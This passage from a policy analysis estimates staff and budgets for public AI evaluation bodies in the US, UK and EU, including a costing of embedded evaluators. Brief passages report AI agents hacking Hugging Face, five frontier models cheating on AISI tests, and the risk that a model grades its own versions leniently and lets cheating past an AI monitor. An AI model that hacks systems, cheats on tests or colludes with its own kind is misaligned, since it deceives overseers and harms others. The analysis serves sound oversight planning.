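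In the same proportions, the limited version would have about 57 posts. It could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but would have little time for industry or the intelligence agencies. The administration's request for 2027 would produce a centre of about this size by adding 34 posts to the current staff, which the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts at 20 to 30.

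The estimate is sensitive to pay. With 185 posts and all other costs unchanged, it would rise as follows:

| Average salary | Where the figure comes from | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $195,200 | IFP's assumption | $84 million |
| $250,600 | The most that staff on the general pay scale can receive, with bonuses | $94 million |
| $300,000 | Illustration | $103 million |
| $500,000 | Roughly the median for software engineers at AI companies, according to the America First Policy Institute | $140 million |

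These totals are probably too low, because pensions and some other costs rise with pay. If every other cost rose in proportion to pay, an average salary of $300,000 would bring the total to $129 million.

IFP also expects tests to be usable for many years before they need major updates, so engineers could build them first and then move to other work. That looks optimistic now that GPT-6.2 Astra has solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every run. The centre would probably have to keep most of those engineers building tests and hire other people for the later work.

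IFP adds that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That figure depends heavily on which budgets are used. AISI's £66 million is about 0.005% of total British public spending, which is roughly £1.35 trillion. The same share of about $7 trillion in federal spending is $340 million. AISI's budget would have to be about £164 million a year for this calculation to give $850 million.

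A more basic flaw in the comparison is that testing a model for hacking ability costs about the same whatever the size of the government that pays for it. A larger government has more agencies to advise, but it doesn't need ten times as many tests. The share of public spending is therefore a better measure of the priority a country gives the work than of what the work costs. AISI's absolute budget of about $89 million is a more useful benchmark, and it is close to IFP's $84 million.

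The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, wants Congress to give the centre $50 million to $100 million a year. It argues mainly from what other countries spend. IFP also compared its staffing figures with AISI's, so the agreement between the two is only partly independent evidence.

### Europe's figure of 160

The think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. As Christoph reports, it recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI models alone. The whole Office was once expected to have about 160 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had already argued for more than 200 in European Business Review in December 2024, using enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the benchmark.

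Pour Demain's figure is plausible. If the Office assigned three officials to supervise each of 20 developers and had another 100 people to build and run tests, about as many as AISI's technical staff, it would need 160 people. With ten developers, it would need 130.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar number for everyone in the Office who works on AI safety. To grow from 36 to 160 by the end of 2030, the Office would need a net increase of about 28 people a year. If staff stayed for six years on average, it would also have to replace about 16 a year, bringing the total to about 44 hires a year. It recruited 27 technology specialists in its first two rounds.

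Money is a smaller obstacle. If each post cost €150,000 a year in total, employing 160 people would cost €24 million a year, or about 0.01% of the EU's annual budget.

### What money doesn't buy

AISI and the American centre needed legal protection as well as money. A larger budget would not have got AISI early access to Mythos 5.1 or kept the American centre publishing.

H.R. 9363, which a House committee approved in June, would put the American centre into law. In April Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). It would also establish the centre inside NIST, but only for six years. It would authorise $10 million for 2027, about what the centre already gets. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

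A statute for the centre also has support on the right. The America First Policy Institute wants one partly to stop a future administration from giving the centre work on diversity and inclusion. Some Democrats would probably want it to study discrimination, so the parties may agree that the centre needs a law but disagree about what the law should require it to do.

Governments would need a legal right of access. The EU has one and has begun to use the powers that go with it. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A parliamentary committee recommended statutory access for Britain in November, but Parliament has not legislated.

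Lieu's bill, by contrast, would not require companies to share any data with the centre, and it would bar every American government body from using what a company did share to regulate that company. This might encourage developers to be open. But if the centre found a dangerous flaw with a developer's help, a regulator would have to prove the flaw again from other evidence.

Evaluators need secure computers for classified tests and for models whose weights a foreign government might steal. In 2025 the US military command for the Middle East bought 28 advanced Nvidia chips for classified work. Its chief data officer thought nobody else in the Defense Department had as much computing power on classified networks.

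The America First Policy Institute proposes that Congress direct the Energy and War Departments to build or convert secure data centres with at least 100,000 such chips, perhaps within 18 months. The Pentagon was already drafting technical standards for secure data centres when the institute made its proposal. At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $2.5 billion, about 30 times the annual budget in IFP's full estimate. The centre would need only a small part of such a facility. IFP's computing allowance of $5.7 million would rent about 217 chips for a year at an assumed $3 an hour each, though classified computing would cost more.

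Lieu's bill would hold the centre to federal scientific integrity rules, which are meant to prevent officials from suppressing or distorting research. Staff and outsiders could report violations anonymously. The bill would also require a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget and goals, but the report would not have to include test results. A stronger clause would require the centre to publish every evaluation within, say, 90 days, unless its director told Congress in writing why security required an exception. Under that clause, the centre could not legally have stayed silent since July without giving Congress a written explanation.

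**Fixed terms for leaders.** Under Lieu's bill, the director of NIST or someone the director chose would lead the centre, without a fixed term. A fixed term alone would offer little protection against dismissal. The US commissioner of labor statistics has a statutory four-year term, but Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, within hours of a weak jobs report. Congress would also have to limit the grounds for dismissal, and the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to do so.

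Lieu's bill would have NIST brief Congress on how the government could support "industry-led" standards work, and would start a pilot programme to support standards meetings in the United States. Holding meetings there would save American officials some travel, but someone would still have to attend and read the drafts. At IFP's cost per post, five officials working full-time on AI standards would cost $1.75 million a year, about 2% of the full budget. Having them read drafts early may be the best value in the estimate.

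### Who pays

A public institute can get its money from several places, and each gives somebody a way to put pressure on it.

| Source of money | Who can cut it off | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct appropriations | Congress | Politicians punish unwelcome findings, or a budget dispute freezes spending |
| Transfers within NIST | NIST's leadership | The institute competes with other laboratories for money every year |
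| Payments from other agencies for evaluations | Each agency | The institute tests what its customers want tested |
| Industry fees set by law | Congress, when the law comes up for renewal | Companies bargain over the agency's goals |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors may own shares in AI developers |

NIST could raise the centre's budget without waiting for Congress. According to IFP, NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of the flexible part. That money would come from NIST's other laboratories, many of which the administration is already trying to cut, and the next director could reverse the transfer.

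Drug and nuclear regulators show how industry fees can work. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which used the money to hire reviewers, and reviews became much faster. The fees now fund about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. Congress renews them every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate performance goals such as review deadlines. Critics argue that this gives companies too much say over their regulator's priorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, so if many plants closed, it would have to spread its costs over those that remained.

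AI developers could easily afford similar fees. If six companies shared the $84 million equally, each would pay $14 million a year, or 0.07% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The law should set the fee by a formula and require companies to pay it regardless of their test results. A voluntary contribution would be worse, because a developer could stop paying after a bad result.

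The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund outside evaluators. The body would resemble the central fund that paid pollution auditors in Gujarat.

The EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could accept gifts from companies and charities. The bill's sponsors introduced it in the previous Congress and again in the current one. IFP called its passage uncertain, and it has the same January deadline as the other bills.

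IFP wants the foundation to support fellowships and partnerships while Congress keeps paying for the centre's core work. This limit is sensible because much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from people who became rich in technology, some of them from shares in AI developers. It is less of a problem for such donors to fund a fellowship than a safety test.

### What Amodei's plan would demand

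All these estimates are for institutes that mostly advise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something more demanding. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for American legislation on frontier models:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
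2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control. The government can block a release, and even training or internal use.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, separates the completion of a much more capable model from its use in building the next one.
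5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The case for putting evaluators inside companies is that some dangers arise long before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has taken steps to become such an evaluator, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

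GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would cover how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents may access, and whether its models behave as intended.

Neither source gives staff numbers, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the law covers six developers, and each submits four models a year for testing. Each embedded team has a leader and three people for each of GovAI's areas. Testing each model takes 12 testers six weeks, and each tester works 44 weeks a year.

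| Work | Assumption | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | 10 at each of 6 developers | 60 |
| Testing | 24 models × 12 people × 6 weeks ÷ 44 | 39 |
| Building and updating tests | 1.8 posts per tester, the ratio of the two budgets in IFP's estimate | 70 |
| Reviewing risk assessments and incidents | 2 per developer | 12 |
| Decisions to block a model, and appeals | Lawyers and technical advisers | 15 |
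| Waiting periods and the overall pace | A small monitoring team | 10 |
| Support | 1 for every 8 of the above | 26 |
| Total | | 232 |

This would cost about $105 million a year, based on IFP's figures for pay, overhead, contracts and computing. The number of posts depends heavily on the assumptions. The total falls to about 158 with four developers, two models a year each and embedded teams of six, and rises to about 378 with eight developers, eight models a year each and teams of 15. Both cases keep 70 test builders, because the same tests can be used on many models.

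Some of these people could work for private organisations. If those organisations supplied every embedded evaluator and tester, the government would still need about 107 specialists for the remaining work, plus more to check the organisations.

The central estimate of 232 staff is roughly eight to twelve times the American centre's current staff. AISI took almost three years to hire its first 100 technical staff, about 35 to 40 a year. At 40 a year, the United States would need about five years to reach 232. If a law took effect sooner, the government would have to rely heavily on outside evaluators at first.

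The 60-day waiting period would make the work more manageable because it leaves time to run a six-week test, write the report and discuss it. Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days. To finish the same test in that time, an agency would need about three times as many testers at once, and some work, such as a long run on a cyber range, doesn't go faster with more people.

Companies have started to admit evaluators even though no law requires it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources,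 or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. More staff would solve the resource problem, but would not give evaluators more access or their findings more weight.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan is not yet a bill and has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be more willing to cooperate after the midterm elections.

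### Reasons for spending less, or later

Some people would rather decide what the centre is for before enlarging it. The America First Policy Institute wants a much larger budget for the centre, but also complains that it has more missions than people and no clear focus. IFP priced a list of tasks that the White House recommended and could change at any time. If Congress later chose a narrower mission, the centre might have hired people for work it no longer needed, such as organising hackathons.

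Waiting to build capacity is also risky, because a law can create a duty to pass a test on a fixed date even if nobody has built the test by then. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state.

The government could start with the work that almost any mission would need. In IFP's estimate, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring the field and running evaluations together cost $38.3 million before support and overhead, nearly three-quarters of the $52 million. Congress could pay for this part now and decide about the rest once it has settled the centre's mission.

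Another objection is that public tests duplicate what companies and private evaluators already do. IFP partly agrees, and assigns few staff to tests of general ability because industry is already good at them. It would still have the centre run and review some of those tests as an independent check on the results.

Duplicating tests is most wasteful when a government repeats a good public benchmark on a model that several others have already tested. It is much less wasteful when the test depends on classified knowledge, or when the only existing result comes from the company selling the model. A public institute could repeat a tenth of developers' own tests, chosen at random so that developers could not predict which results it would check. This would leave most of its staff free for work that nobody else can do.

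The shortage of specialists is harder to overcome. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, and the American centre has 20 to 30, or about 160 in all. If the European unit grew to 160 and the American centre filled the 149 main posts in IFP's estimate, the three bodies would need about 410 people, two and a half times as many. They would recruit some of them from one another and others from developers' safety teams, which might leave those companies less careful.

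The limited supply of specialists is a good reason for governments to expand their technical staff steadily and train new people, but a weaker reason not to expand at all. A specialist who moves from a developer to a public institute can examine several companies' models instead of one. Expansion is most wasteful when governments all try to hire experienced people in the same few months, because they then mostly push up one another's costs. Training graduates takes longer but adds to the total number of specialists.

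### How much work AI tools could take over

AI could relieve part of the shortage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies, and much of an evaluator's work is code. Models can write test tasks, set up simulated networks, try different prompts and grade answers. They can also read the records of test runs. IFP notes that evaluators may have to go through hundreds of pages of these records to find out why a model succeeded or failed.

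If AI tools halved the work of building tests and cut the work of running them by two-thirds, the estimate for Amodei's plan would fall from 70 test builders to 35 and from 39 testers to 13. With the other work unchanged, the total would fall from 206 specialists to 145, or by about 30%. Embedded evaluators would still have to question a company's staff, and an official would still have to explain to a judge why the government blocked a model. Some of the saving would disappear if faster AI development meant that more models needed testing and tests became obsolete sooner.

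Evaluators also have to check the AI tools they use. The best ones come from the companies under examination, and when AISI tested five frontier models for cheating, all five cheated. A model might grade another version of itself too leniently, or miss a trick it would use itself. An institute can reduce this risk by using models from several developers, but those models may all miss the same problems.

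Spot checks by people can miss cheating that an AI reader has overlooked unless the sample is large. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test-run records contain cheating, and an AI reader flags 90 of them but clears the other ten along with all the honest runs. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the missed ten, people would have to read about 2,600 of the cleared records at random. It would take less work to plant 50 known cases of cheating among the records and count how many the AI reader catches. But inventing cases that resemble real cheating requires experienced evaluators, who are the hardest to hire.
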